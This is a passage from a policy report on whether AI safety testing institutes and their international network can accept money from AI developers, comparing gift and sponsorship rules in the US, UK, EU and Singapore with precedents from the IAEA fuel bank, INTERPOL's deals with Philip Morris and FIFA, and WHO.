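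DSIT already has a suitable model in the register of interests it published for the chair of UK AISI. He had to declare any financial or other interests, including those of close relatives, that might conflict with his public duties. The register also includes his wife's investments in companies outside the institute's work. Adding seven more entries of this kind would take little effort.

### An evaluator with money from the companies it evaluates

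Unlike an adviser, who can withdraw from a decision, UK AISI has to test its backers' models, because such testing is one of its main tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all worked with it to test their most advanced models, according to UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Two of the three support the Alignment Project. The same two work with the institute to find and fix weaknesses in their systems, according to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. All of this cooperation is voluntary.

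Whether this amounts to an institutional conflict of interest depends on how much the institute needs the companies' money. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year. OpenAI's contribution equals about 8% of one year's funding and is for outside researchers, so no tester at the institute would have to lose a salary if OpenAI never gave again. The institute's financial dependence is therefore weak, much weaker than in the earlier example of an institute that gets a fifth of its testing budget from one company.

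A subtler pressure could come from the institute's wish to keep the fund going. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "urgent and under-resourced" at the launch. Suppose UK AISI finds a serious flaw in a backer's model in the same month it asks the company to help pay for another round. Even if the company makes no threat, the institute's managers might soften a sentence or delay a report for a few weeks, and outsiders could not distinguish this from ordinary editing. There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened, or that UK AISI has treated backers' models more leniently than others.

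The companies could already put pressure on the institute more effectively by refusing it early access to their models. The British government also has wider interests in some of these companies. In July 2025, the month the fund began, the government signed an agreement with OpenAI on security research, infrastructure and the use of AI in public services, as reported in Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The fund therefore adds only a little to the companies' influence, but critics can point to it more easily than to a private conversation about access.

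The institute's reputation may suffer more than its judgement. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented its researchers as working "away from the conflicts of interest they’d face in the industry". That is harder to claim for an institute whose research fund takes the industry's money. The funding has caused little public dispute so far. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) quoted Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, warning against too much dependence on foreign technology companies. He was concerned about national control over data and infrastructure, not the impartiality of tests, and his firm competes with two of the backers.

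### The reasons for accepting the money

The simplest argument for the arrangement is that it made more research possible. Transformer compared the fund's initial £15 million (about $20 million) with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder, which the article disclosed. The companies also provided computing power that few universities can afford. AWS argued that its free credits would let researchers run experiments on controlling AI models and stress-test their safety.

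OpenAI said it contributed because independent teams are needed. In its view, developers are best placed to do research that requires access to the newest models, but outsiders can explore ideas that do not fit any company's plans. Such work would be especially valuable if companies' current methods stop working for more capable systems. OpenAI also noted that UK AISI already had partners, a grant process and many reviewed proposals, so the company did not have to build its own programme.

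This reasoning is fairly convincing, partly because OpenAI would benefit from better alignment methods whoever discovers them. It also supports leaving the choice of projects to the institute. If the research is valuable because it is independent of companies' plans, companies should have no reason to want a say in which projects win. The rule that lets every funder score applications is then hard to justify, at least when the funder is an AI developer.

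Another defence is that the grants are separate from the testing of models. The institute and the companies do not seem to have made this argument explicitly in their announcements, but it follows from how the fund works. The money supports outside researchers, who receive the same amount whatever the test results. The separation would be firmer if a rule kept the staff who raise money from companies apart from the staff who test those companies' models, but the fund's public documents contain no such rule.

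The separation is also less complete than it looks, because some of the research could change how people judge AI models. Bei Jiang, at the University of Alberta, is working on ways to estimate failures so rare that ordinary tests never reveal them. Her colleague Linglong Kong wants to find out whether developers can rely on corrective training after a model's release or need more fundamental safeguards. A finding that corrective training is unreliable would be bad for every developer that backs the fund. CIFAR has disclosed that it pays for both projects, so readers have little reason to suspect that a developer's money influenced the results, but they cannot check this for the projects that OpenAI's money supports.

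## How member governments can accept outside money

Whether the British rules on gifts apply to OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project depends on who received the money. The same would be true of any sponsored Network project, because the law that binds the recipient, whether a member or a separate organisation, determines who approves the gift, which conflicts of interest officials must check and what the public learns.

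The American, British and EU rules are fairly strict about who may give money but much less strict about public disclosure. Singapore has a foundation alongside its institute, so most of these questions arise outside government.

### The United States: gifts to the Commerce Department

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, whose Secretary has a general power to accept gifts of property that help the department's work (FindLaw, *15 U.S.C. § 1522*, 2024). Money goes into a separate Treasury fund, and the department must use it "as nearly as possible" on the donor's terms. This suits project sponsorship, since a company can specify a project and expect the department to spend the money on it.

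Under the US Department of Commerce's internal order *Gifts and Bequests* (2009), the Secretary must approve any gift worth more than $35,000. The Assistant Secretary for Administration must approve gifts that come with unusual conditions or commit the department to work outside its regular programmes. Officials may accept a gift only if it is not payment for a favour and a reasonable person who knew all the facts would not question the department's integrity. They must consider who the donor is, the gift's purpose and size, and whether the department is handling any matter that affects the donor.

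The rules for asking for gifts are stricter. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Guidelines for Soliciting Gifts and Support for Agency Activities* (2022), officials may not approach anyone who has or is seeking a contract, grant or licence from the agency, companies in an industry it regulates, or anyone with an interest in a controversial matter before it. Under the guidelines, the agency may not accept gifts from these sources at all, which goes further than the 2009 order. On a strict reading, neither a cloud company that sells services to the department nor a chip maker that needs an export licence from it could sponsor a test, though this depends on whether "agency" means NIST or the whole department.

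Under the guidelines, officials should also approach trade associations before individual companies. This prevents favouritism towards one firm, but it works less well for AI testing because all the developers may want lenient tests. Following the advice could lead to an arrangement like the AI Safety Fund, with an industry body in charge of the money.

The US Department of Commerce's power to accept gifts is poorly suited to in-kind contributions. According to *Gifts to the Government* (2024), a checklist from the department's ethics lawyers, a gift must be property, not services, unless it pays for travel. Cash and computer hardware qualify. Computing credits and access to a model over the internet look more like services, although a testing institute may need them most. The 2009 order does not count free personal services as gifts, so a company might be able to lend an engineer without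 anyone having to fill in the gift form.

For gifts that do count, an official has to complete that form within 30 days and state the gift's value, including anything given in kind. The order requires the actual value of what the department has received, or an estimate if the gift is still to come. It does not specify whether value means the market price or the donor's cost. The finance office then keeps a record of each gift's source, purpose and amount.

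The order and the two sets of guidance do not require the department to publish the form or the record. Officials may thank a donor on a website or in a speech, but they don't have to. If they stay silent, an outsider would probably have to file a freedom of information request to find out about the gift.

### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST can also take contributions through a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Members of the NIST AI Consortium normally sign one. NIST gave the consortium its present name on 29 May 2026 and invited new members to join the more than 280 organisations it had brought together (NIST, 2026). Microsoft, Google and OpenAI are among them, according to MeriTalk.

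Members of NIST's consortium contribute expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure for projects or space for meetings, but NIST does not list money among the contributions. The consortium therefore accepts the kinds of support that the gift rules handle worst. Organisations from other countries may also join, which could be useful for a Network project.

According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST screens all applicants under internal procedures and chooses among complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. The public documents do not describe a test for conflicts of interest. NIST avoids the most obvious conflict by not evaluating commercial products in the consortium, so a company cannot join to get a good result for its own model. But the consortium's task groups develop measurement methods, templates for documenting AI systems and early drafts of testing standards,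 and a lenient standard could be worth more to a developer than one good test result.

The agreement also restricts what members may tell the public. They can use a set paragraph about their participation, repost NIST's own announcements and submit other texts, such as newspaper articles, for clearance. A company would apparently need NIST's permission to publish the value of the computing power it had contributed. Only members receive the complete list of the consortium's activities. Outsiders may know that a company belongs to the consortium but not which project it supports or how much its contribution is worth.

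### The United Kingdom: a register and an annual report

UK AISI is part of a ministry, so it comes under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook for government spending. Donations and sponsorship both count as gifts under the rulebook. A department must keep a register of the gifts it receives, with their estimated value and what happened to them. It does not have to mention them in its accounts unless it or the Treasury sees a special need to tell Parliament, and the rules on gifts do not require it to publish the register.

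The rules are much stricter for gifts a department makes than for gifts it receives. To give away something worth more than £300,000, a department needs the Treasury's approval, must notify the House of Commons at least 14 sitting days in advance, and must list the gift individually in its accounts. The difference makes sense if the aim is to stop officials from giving away public property. A gift from a company costs taxpayers little or nothing, so it causes less concern under these rules, even if it threatens the department's independence.

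The Treasury is more careful about free services. A department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending, has to consider what happens if the supplier stops providing the service. The department may then have to pay for something it has come to rely on, and the supplier may have an advantage over its competitors when the department buys. Free computing credits carry much the same risks.

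The accounting officer is responsible for incoming gifts, though the rulebook does not name a particular official who must approve them. The accounting officer needs the Treasury's consent for anything "novel, contentious or repercussive", meaning roughly unusual, controversial or likely to have consequences for other departments. The Treasury expanded its guidance on this phrase in 2026, according to a letter to departments from David Fairbrother, its Officer of Accounts, but its list of changes does not mention the rules on gifts. An AI developer's offer to sponsor a government test of AI models would plausibly be novel and contentious, so the ministry should probably ask the Treasury before accepting.

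Older rules on sponsorship require more disclosure. The UK government issued guidance on sponsorship to departments in an annex to *The Governments Response to the Sixth Report from the Committee on Standards* (2000). A minister later confirmed to Parliament, in Hansard's *Energy Industry*, that departments would disclose individual amounts above £5,000 in their annual reports. The Government Communication Service's *Planning and Delivering Effective Communications Partnership Strategies* repeats the duty to disclose but omits the threshold. It also tells officials not to partner with a company that is in significant commercial negotiations with their organisation, and never to promise a partner full confidentiality.

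It is unclear how far this guidance would bind UK AISI. The Communication Service wrote it for publicity campaigns, although it meant the basic principles to apply to other partnerships. The text still mentions the Competition Commission, which closed in 2014. A ministry could follow the Treasury's rules and record the gift in an unpublished register, or follow the sponsorship guidance and disclose it in the annual report, which might appear more than a year after the money arrived.

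British practice is clearer on how to value in-kind support. Long-standing civil service guidance values it at what the department would have had to pay for the same thing, whatever it cost the sponsor. This works for computing credits, which have a market price, but not for early access to an unreleased model, which no one sells.

### The European Union: donations, sponsorship and RAISE

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, represents the EU in the Network. The EU's financial rules, *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2024/2509* (2024), have one article on donations and another on corporate sponsorship. Both articles predate the 2024 revision of the rules, and the conditions described here come from the earlier texts.

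The Commission could accept any donation, but it needed authorisation from the European Parliament and the Council of national governments if the donation was worth €50,000 or more and would cost the EU more than 10% of its value, including follow-up costs. The two bodies had two months to object. A €500,000 donation for a test would go to both if the AI Office had to spend more than €50,000 of its own on the project, which could easily happen once it counts staff time. Of the routes compared here, only this one can routinely send donations to elected politicians for approval. As in Britain, the requirement depends on the cost to the public, regardless of the donor's interest in the result.

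Sponsorship must not create a conflict of interest, and sponsors may not finance the whole activity. In return, a sponsor may receive only publicity for its name or trademark. If the support is worth more than €5,000, a public register must list the sponsor and the type of event or activity, but the article does not require it to list the amount.

An AI developer might well fail the conflict test at the EU's AI Office. The office is the only member institute that also enforces regulation, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. A developer that sponsored one of the office's tests would be helping the body that enforces the AI Act against it.

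The Commission has been more open to company support for science in general. In October 2026 it launched RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a scheme in which companies and foundations pledge resources to researchers. According to the Brussels Times, the first to make pledges were Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI developer Mistral, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the drug maker Sanofi and the publishers Elsevier and Frontiers. Contributors can offer access to AI models, computing power, software licences, data or training, and some may also give money.

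Pledges have to show sustained support for science beyond the organisation's direct commercial interests. The condition is sensible but hard to apply, because free products can help science and also lead to sales. A laboratory that builds its methods around Nvidia's chips or Google's models, for example, may later pay for them. The newspaper's report does not mention who judges whether a pledge meets the condition or how the pledged resources are valued.

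RAISE improves on the 2024 pledges for research on synthetic content in one respect, because the Commission plans an annual review, with pledges and progress presented at future summits. If the Commission also publishes who received help and how much, outsiders will be able to check whether the promised help arrived. However, the scheme supports researchers, so the AI Office would need separate authority to accept help with its own tests.

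### Singapore: a foundation beside the institute

Singapore's institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre that received a S$50 million setup grant in 2022. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, lists IMDA, the state agency for the digital sector, and the AI Verify Foundation as the institute's two parent bodies. IMDA set up the foundation, and companies support it as members. The think tank thought the foundation gave Singapore some flexibility that the EU lacks.

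The foundation appeals to sponsors mainly because it is a separate body and can deal with companies without turning every contribution into a gift to a ministry. Approval, conflict checks, disclosure and the valuation of in-kind support then depend largely on the foundation's own constitution and membership terms. These could work better than the government rules if they are strict and public, or worse if they are not.

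Membership also differs from project sponsorship because a member's support continues from year to year and helps keep the organisation running, which gives the foundation more reason to keep its members satisfied. If companies also help to set the foundation's direction, they are both funders and advisers, a combination that Adan and her co-authors left unresolved for the Network's working groups.

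### One gift of €500,000

Suppose a developer gives €500,000 for a test of how well models from several developers, including its own, resist misuse in six languages. If the test covered only the donor's model, the payment might not be a gift. The Treasury defines a gift as something donated without preconditions or any expectation of a return, and the Commerce Department may not accept a gift in exchange for a service. The department's order treats payments for services separately, so the company would be a customer and different rules would apply.

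| Route | Who approves | What the rules make public | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to the US Commerce Department | The Secretary | Nothing; an internal form records donor and value | Form due within 30 days |
| NIST AI Consortium (computing power instead of cash) | NIST | No value or project for each contribution | No date |
| Gift to the British ministry | Accounting officer, probably with Treasury consent | Nothing under the Treasury's rules; the gift under the sponsorship guidance | Annual report |
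| Donation to the EU | The Commission; Parliament and Council can object if costs exceed €50,000 | No register in the donation article | Two months for objections |
| Sponsorship of an EU activity (computing power instead of cash) | The Commission | Sponsor and type of activity | No date in the article |
| AI Verify Foundation | The foundation | Depends on its own terms | Depends on its own terms |

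So the same contribution could appear in a public register in Brussels, in an annual report in London or only on an internal form in Washington. A sponsor that wanted to avoid attention could choose the recipient that discloses least. If a sponsor wanted to be open, the consortium agreement might restrict what it could announce.

None of the government rules described here requires the institute to name the sponsor in the test report itself, where most readers would look first. Someone comparing the models is unlikely to search a ministry's annual report for the companies that paid for the comparison. An institute can easily solve this by adding a paragraph on funding to the test report, and the American, British and EU gift rules don't seem to prevent that.

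The conflict rules would affect the €500,000 more than the disclosure rules would. The Commerce Department might have to refuse the money if the developer was also a contractor, and the AI Office might have to if it was enforcing the law against the developer. The British ministry might have to refuse money from a company with which it was negotiating a contract. These are good rules, but they exclude many of the companies that have both an interest in AI testing and money to spare. Foundations would pass the checks more easily, unless their wealth comes from the same companies.

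### Choosing a receiving body

The quickest choice would be for one lead member to accept the money. It already has a bank account, lawyers and auditors, so the Network would not have to create anything. The UK is the obvious candidate, since it coordinates the Network and already runs a research fund with company money. But the other nine members would have to accept British rules and trust a British minister not to change the project. The lead member would also take on the whole institutional conflict of interest, and UK AISI already tests the models of several likely donors.

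Sharing the money with other members could be difficult too. American law allows the Commerce Department to use gifts only for its own work, so to pay for a Kenyan team's tests, it would have to argue that they helped that work. Its guidelines also forbid officials to use donations they have solicited to send federal employees to meetings. A ministry that makes grants, as the British one does, could pass the money on more easily, though each recipient would have to accept its grant conditions.

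The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation, could receive contributions on behalf of all the members. It has legal personality and permanent staff, no AI developer depends on it to test a particular model, and it would not soon need a sponsor's cooperation. However, Kenya and Singapore are not OECD members and the EU takes part in its work without a vote, so three of the Network's ten members would have no vote in the body that held the money. The OECD would also apply its own financial rules and probably charge for administration. Negotiating such an arrangement might not be worthwhile for a single €500,000 test.

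A new foundation would give the Network the most freedom to write suitable rules. Its statutes could require it to publish every contribution within a month, value in-kind support by a common method and refuse money from companies whose models are being tested. They could also give all ten members equal representation on the board. The WHO Foundation, which raises private money for the World Health Organization, shows that an intergovernmental body can put a separate organisation between itself and its donors.

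A foundation needs staff and an office before it can receive its first gift, and the Network has no budget to pay for them. If companies covered these costs, the foundation would depend on them before its first project began. A separate administrator can also close, as the Meridian Institute did. The AI Safety Fund, which it administered, then kept its written rules but lost its independence from industry. A foundation is worth setting up only if the members expect many contributions and are willing to pay its running costs themselves.

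For a first project, a lead member is the most practical body to receive the money, provided it agrees in writing to disclose more than its own law requires. Before the test starts, it would have to publish its contract with the sponsor, along with the amount and the value assigned to any in-kind contributions. The other members would need the right to see the accounts. If the lead member refused these terms, the OECD would be the better choice despite the extra cost.

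## Two sponsored projects of intergovernmental bodies: the IAEA fuel bank and INTERPOL's work on illicit trade

An intergovernmental organisation such as the OECD can accept money in its own name, but this settles only which body signs the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, accepted $50 million from an American non-profit for a reserve of reactor fuel. Its members approved the reserve with no votes against. INTERPOL, through which the police forces of 190 countries cooperate, accepted €15 million from the tobacco company Philip Morris International for work on illicit trade and €20 million from FIFA, the governing body of world football, for work on match-fixing. Both agreements embarrassed INTERPOL, which has since rewritten its rules on outside money.

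### The offer of a fuel bank

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, and the plants that produce it can also make material for bombs. A country that fears losing its foreign supplier has a reason to build its own plant. An international reserve weakens that reason by giving the country another source if its supplier cuts it off.

In September 2006 Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), offered the IAEA $50 million towards a reserve of this kind. The investor Warren Buffett, who advised NTI, supplied the money. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank*, the offer required one or more member states to add $100 million and the agency to approve the reserve. The offer would expire after two years, though Buffett later agreed to three one-year extensions.

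The $100 million demand was a matching condition, meaning that a funder pays only if others contribute in a fixed proportion. Buffett insisted on the two-to-one ratio because he wanted governments to do more than express support. The deadline pressed them to act and kept early pledges from being tied up indefinitely.

The governments took two and a half years to raise the matching funds. The United States pledged $50 million in December 2007, Norway $5 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million and the EU up to €24.4 million. Kuwait's $10 million completed the match in March 2009. Nuclear Engineering International put the total at about $157 million, so NTI's share was just under a third.

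### What governments decided

Getting the fuel bank approved was harder than funding it. Some IAEA members suspected that it would be used to argue against their own enrichment plants. NTI's notice of the 2006 offer, *International Fuel Bank*, did little to reassure them, because it described the reserve as being for nations that had chosen to rely on foreign fuel and "therefore have no indigenous enrichment facilities". In January 2010 the agency's secretariat assured members that a state could use the bank without giving up its right to enrich uranium.

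The agency's 35-member Board of Governors approved the bank on 3 December 2010, with 28 votes in favour, six abstentions and one absence. The United States and other countries had submitted the resolution, according to Kyodo News' *IAEA agrees on establishment of int'l nuclear fuel bank* (2010).

NTI left the remaining decisions to the agency, including who could use the bank, how it would work and where it would be. Under the agency's rules, a state can ask for uranium only when it cannot buy any on the market or from another government. The state must accept comprehensive IAEA inspections and have no unresolved inspection issues before the board. It must also pay the market price, and the agency uses the money to refill the reserve.

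Only Kazakhstan formally offered to host the bank. Negotiations over safety, security and costs lasted until August 2015. Kazakhstan agreed to store up to 90 tonnes of uranium, build the facility and pay for storage, while the IAEA pays it one euro a year. The IAEA owns and controls the bank, and launched it more than ten years after Nunn's offer, according to Power World Analysis' *IAEA Low Enriched Uranium Bank Launches in Kazakhstan*.

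### How far the donor set the agenda

Governments had discussed shared fuel facilities for decades before NTI made its offer, and the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had publicly argued for them in 2003. But governments had not acted. NTI offered $50 million for one version of the idea, with a set price and date, rather than for whatever the agency thought would best slow the spread of enrichment. Some critics wanted the project to include a plant that turns uranium into finished fuel, since countries would otherwise still depend on companies for that step. The bank holds only uranium. This may well have been the right choice, because reactors use many types of fuel, but NTI had made it before the agency's board began its debate.

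The matching condition increased NTI's influence, since its $50 million helped to direct about $107 million of public money. By the time the board voted, four governments and the EU had pledged funds and had a reason to want the bank approved. But the conditions also let governments stop the project, because NTI's offer would have ended if they had refused either to pay or to approve the bank.

NTI also campaigned for its proposal. Its president, Charles Curtis, and his colleague Corey Hinderstein spent months meeting undecided delegations. Nunn pressed American officials to push for progress, and in 2014 he urged the IAEA and Kazakhstan to finish their negotiations in a New York Times article. On the day of the vote, Curtis and Hinderstein had passes for the boardroom but listened from an empty office in the same building, because they knew that some members might resent a private organisation's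 role. This was tactful, but it did not make the decision independent of NTI, which had chosen the project and lobbied for it. Governments could tolerate NTI's involvement fairly easily because it sold neither uranium nor reactors.

### What Philip Morris wanted from INTERPOL

In June 2012 Philip Morris International announced that it would give INTERPOL €15 million to help fight trafficking in illicit goods, including tobacco. The company pledged the money over three years, and INTERPOL planned to gather intelligence, train police officers and run joint operations against smugglers, according to Professional Security. Tobacco Tactics' *INTERPOL*, a critical account of the deal, equates the gift with 25% of INTERPOL's annual budget, but this compares three years of funding with one year's budget of €60 million. The €5 million a year was about 8% of that budget.

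Tobacco companies lose sales to counterfeiters, so they have an ordinary business reason to support police work against them. But Philip Morris also had a tracking system to promote. Governments were negotiating a protocol on illicit trade under the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty. The protocol would create a need for such systems by requiring a unique marking on every packet, so that officials could trace smuggled cigarettes back to the point where they left the legal trade.

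*Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018) describes how Philip Morris adapted its own system, Codentify, for tracking and tracing. Codentify prints a 12-character code on each packet. In 2010 the company licensed it for free to its three main competitors, and a year later the four firms set up the Digital Coding and Tracking Association to promote it to governments.

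The companies had good reason to want control of the tracking system. A manufacturer earns its money when it sells to a distributor, even if smugglers later get the cigarettes. An independent system could reveal how much of the black market consists of the companies' own products. Customs seizures from 2011 and 2012 suggest that the companies' share was about 70%, with counterfeits at only 7%. These figures do not prove that the companies helped the smugglers, but the EU had accused them of that in court. Philip Morris settled its part of the case in 2004 by agreeing to pay $1.25 billion over 12 years.

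The protocol, adopted in November 2012, forbids governments to delegate tracking to the tobacco industry. Codentify therefore had to look independent, and INTERPOL's support could help. In July 2012 INTERPOL announced an online register of tools for checking whether products are genuine, and plans to work with the companies' association to give police access to Codentify through it. A manager at British American Tobacco wrote in an internal email that INTERPOL's involvement would "reinforce the credibility" of the association, and of his own company, with governments. Mediapart reported that in April 2013 INTERPOL's Secretary General, Ronald Noble, announced that INTERPOL's new product-checking platform would be compatible with Codentify.

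The email is evidence of what one manager at another company hoped for. It does not show that Philip Morris paid for an endorsement or that INTERPOL knowingly sold one, and the platform was also compatible with a system for checking medicines. But even without proof of motive, Philip Morris clearly had a direct interest. INTERPOL took its money while helping to bring a system the company had patented to the world's police forces.

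Something very similar could happen in AI testing. A developer might pay an institute to work on a test method the developer had designed, then cite the institute's involvement when governments choose their standard tests. The conflict of interest would be harder to recognise than if the developer had paid for a test of its own model.

### The treaty's parties and INTERPOL's defence

INTERPOL applied for observer status at the Seoul conference that adopted the protocol. The parties postponed the decision, according to Tobacco Tactics, although Tobacco Reporter's *Interpol denied observer status at WHO anti-tobacco meeting in Seoul* (2012) described the outcome as a refusal. They rejected the application at their next conference, in Moscow in October 2014. Article 5.3 of the treaty requires them to protect tobacco policy from the industry's commercial interests, and INTERPOL's acceptance of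 Philip Morris's money went against the spirit of that article, according to WHO's *UN agencies and tobacco industry interference* (2023).

The best account of the debate is an internal company email written that day and later leaked to Reuters. In it, Koddermann (2014) listed the EU, Panama and Costa Rica among the most vocal opponents, along with Kenya, Oman and the Maldives, which each spoke for a region. No party supported INTERPOL. Koddermann was writing to colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the opposition.

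The gift had therefore kept INTERPOL from getting a seat at the conference that oversees international rules on cigarette smuggling, one of the crimes the money was supposed to help fight. The IAEA was already an observer there. The IAEA's checklist for choosing partners excludes manufacturers of products widely considered harmful to health, including tobacco, and the World Health Organization refuses all money from the tobacco industry.

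INTERPOL told Mediapart in 2013 that its agreements acknowledged its independence and left it in full control of how to spend the money. It also said that the EU had agreements with four tobacco companies worth almost $2 billion, and that nobody questioned the EU's independence. This comparison is weak because the EU's agreement with Philip Morris settled a lawsuit, and the companies had to pay more if officials seized large quantities of their cigarettes on the black market. INTERPOL had received a gift, and there is no sign that it had similar power over the donor. The EU also let its agreement with Philip Morris lapse in 2016, according to SEATCA's *EU ends anti-smuggling deal with tobacco firm PMI* (2016).

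INTERPOL's general counsel, Joël Sollier, made a better argument when he told Mediapart that any industry's money would arouse suspicion, and that only those with an interest in a market would pay to fight the crimes in it. The Network has a similar problem, because the companies with the most reason to pay for AI tests are those that sell AI. But Sollier overlooked governments, which also have an interest because they lose tax revenue on smuggled cigarettes. INTERPOL needed the industry's money partly because its member states were not paying enough.

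INTERPOL also said that its governing bodies had approved agreements whenever its rules required it. Sanna Palo, a Finnish member of its Executive Committee, told Mediapart that the committee should be involved in future "not just when it's already signed". Both statements can be true if the 2012 rules let the Secretary General sign a €15 million agreement alone. Late that year, senior police officers from several European countries asked INTERPOL to be more open about its deals with companies. Jürgen Stock, a German police official who later succeeded Noble, led a working group on new rules.

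### FIFA and the exit clause

In May 2011 FIFA gave INTERPOL €20 million for a ten-year programme against match-fixing. FIFA had no product to promote, but match-fixing damages football. The risk was that police would one day have to investigate the donor. By June 2015 FIFA was at the centre of a corruption scandal, and INTERPOL (2015) suspended the agreement.

INTERPOL could do so because the contract had an exit clause, which let one side end the agreement early. FIFA had declared in the contract that "its activities are compatible with the principles, aims and activities of INTERPOL". This wording allowed INTERPOL to freeze the money without waiting for a court to convict anyone. INTERPOL terminated the agreement in July 2015 and returned the €2.9 million it had not spent. DW reported that FIFA was disappointed.

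By then, INTERPOL had used about €17 million, or 86% of the gift, in four years of a programme meant to last ten. An exit clause can stop further spending, but the association with the donor remains, and the recipient must find new money or close the programme. INTERPOL said it was still committed to the work.

The Philip Morris agreement ended at about the same time, but only because its three-year term had expired. INTERPOL did not suspend the agreement after the treaty's parties rejected its application. The contract does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained a clause like FIFA's.

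The right to withdraw from a sponsored AI test should belong mainly to the institute. A company that could withdraw its money halfway through might do so if the early results looked bad. If that left the test unfinished, the company would not need a veto to prevent publication. The safest arrangement would be for the company to pay in full before the test begins and for the institute to return whatever it does not spend.

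### INTERPOL's new rules

INTERPOL's members tightened the rules in stages. INTERPOL's *Extrabudgetary resources* (2013) requires the Secretary General to get the Executive Committee's approval before accepting €500,000 or more from a company or other private donor. An independent due diligence officer checks donors' integrity and reputation. The Secretary General may overrule the officer but must then tell the committee. INTERPOL must end relations with donors that no longer share its basic values.

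A year later, INTERPOL's *Extrabudgetary resources* (2014) limited outside money to 50% of total income and any single donor to 15%. These caps address dependence on donors, which was not the problem in 2012. Philip Morris's annual payment, at 8% of the budget, would have been well below the single-donor limit, as would FIFA's gift if INTERPOL had received it in equal parts over ten years.

INTERPOL's (2015) criteria for accepting company money, adopted that November, are more relevant. A gift must not give the donor an unfair commercial advantage or imply that INTERPOL endorses its products. It must meet a need INTERPOL has already identified, and there must be no conflict of interest, evidence of illegal behaviour or major public controversy about the donor. INTERPOL must also list company contributions on its website, and it refuses anonymous ones. Philip Morris would probably have failed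 at least three of these tests. Six outside experts, including one from the World Health Organization, helped prepare the guidelines.

However, a gift that fails one of the criteria could still go ahead, because officials use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable, weighing its probability against its possible impact. The 15% cap also does not apply to the INTERPOL Foundation for a Safer World, a separate fundraising body, and under its *Principes directeurs concernant la diligence raisonnable* (2015), INTERPOL relies on the foundation's own checks of its donors. If the Network ever set up a foundation, it would need to apply the same limits and checks to the companies behind each gift.

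INTERPOL's disclosure of its external funding has improved slowly. The Heritage Foundation (2022), an American think tank critical of INTERPOL, found public figures on external contributions for 2014 to 2020, but information on new contribution agreements only for 2019 and 2020.

### The agreements compared

| | NTI and the IAEA | Philip Morris and INTERPOL | FIFA and INTERPOL |
|---|---|---|---|
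| Direct interest | None known | Promotion of Codentify; fewer counterfeits | No product, but a possible subject of police investigations |
| Known conditions | States' money, board approval, deadline | Three-year term | Declaration that FIFA's activities are compatible with INTERPOL's |
| Matching funds | $2 from states for each $1 | None known | None known |
| Control of the project | IAEA, after NTI had chosen the idea | INTERPOL, by its own account | INTERPOL |
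| Publication | Main conditions public from the start | Amount and purpose; no public contract found | Amount, purpose and, at the suspension, one clause |
| Exit | Offer would lapse if conditions were not met | Expired in 2015 | INTERPOL suspended, then terminated; unspent money returned |

NTI attached more conditions to its money than the table shows for either of INTERPOL's donors, so a rule against conditional gifts would have blocked the fuel bank, which was the better project. NTI's conditions were public and required governments to agree, whereas INTERPOL signed with Philip Morris before its Executive Committee had a say. If Philip Morris had offered its €15 million on NTI's terms, member states would have had to add €30 million and vote on the plan. Some of the governments that opposed INTERPOL's application in Moscow might then have objected before INTERPOL took the money.

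### If a uranium supplier had paid

A company that sells enriched uranium would have had a direct interest in the fuel bank, because countries that decide against building their own enrichment plants remain customers of the existing ones, and the IAEA had to buy the bank's uranium from a supplier. Some members already feared that the bank was a way to keep them from enriching uranium. If a supplier had offered the money, they could also have argued that the company was protecting its market, and the six members that abstained might have voted against the bank.

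The IAEA's board set a partial precedent in November 2009, a year before it approved the NTI-backed bank, when it accepted a Russian proposal for a reserve of low-enriched uranium. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, operated the reserve and had stored 120 tonnes there by December 2010. Rosatom also sells nuclear fuel abroad, so the board evidently did not consider a supplier's involvement disqualifying.

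But Russia was offering its own uranium on its own territory, so its interests were obvious. As a member state, it also had to defend the plan before other governments. A company that paid for the IAEA's bank would have benefited from the agency's reputation for neutrality without having to do that. The agency's partner checklist might not have excluded such a company, because the published part concerns harmful products, and a donor whose product is harmless can still profit from the project it pays for.

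A uranium supplier's money might have been acceptable as a small part of the total, if the company had stayed out of the design and agreed not to sell uranium to the bank. It would have been much harder to accept if the supplier had been the first donor, as NTI was, and had picked the project, set the deadline and lobbied the delegations. That campaign made NTI look committed, but coming from a uranium company it would have looked like an attempt to win sales.

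The fuel bank would also have been easier than an AI test to protect from a self-interested donor. Inspectors can weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment, whoever paid for it. A test report depends on many judgements about questions, graders and wording, and a reader who distrusts the sponsor may be unable to check them. An AI developer that sponsors a test of its own models is therefore in a weaker position than the uranium supplier, even if it accepts every condition NTI set.

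## The World Health Organization's rules for outside funders

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, probably has the most detailed rules on outside funders of any intergovernmental organisation. Its member states adopted these rules, the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, in May 2016 to prevent undue influence and conflicts of interest (Intellectual Property Watch, 2016). Under the framework, WHO does not normally accept a company's money for a project in which that company has a direct commercial stake. If WHO tested AI models, it would therefore probably not let a developer sponsor a test of the developer's own models.

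### Who counts as a company

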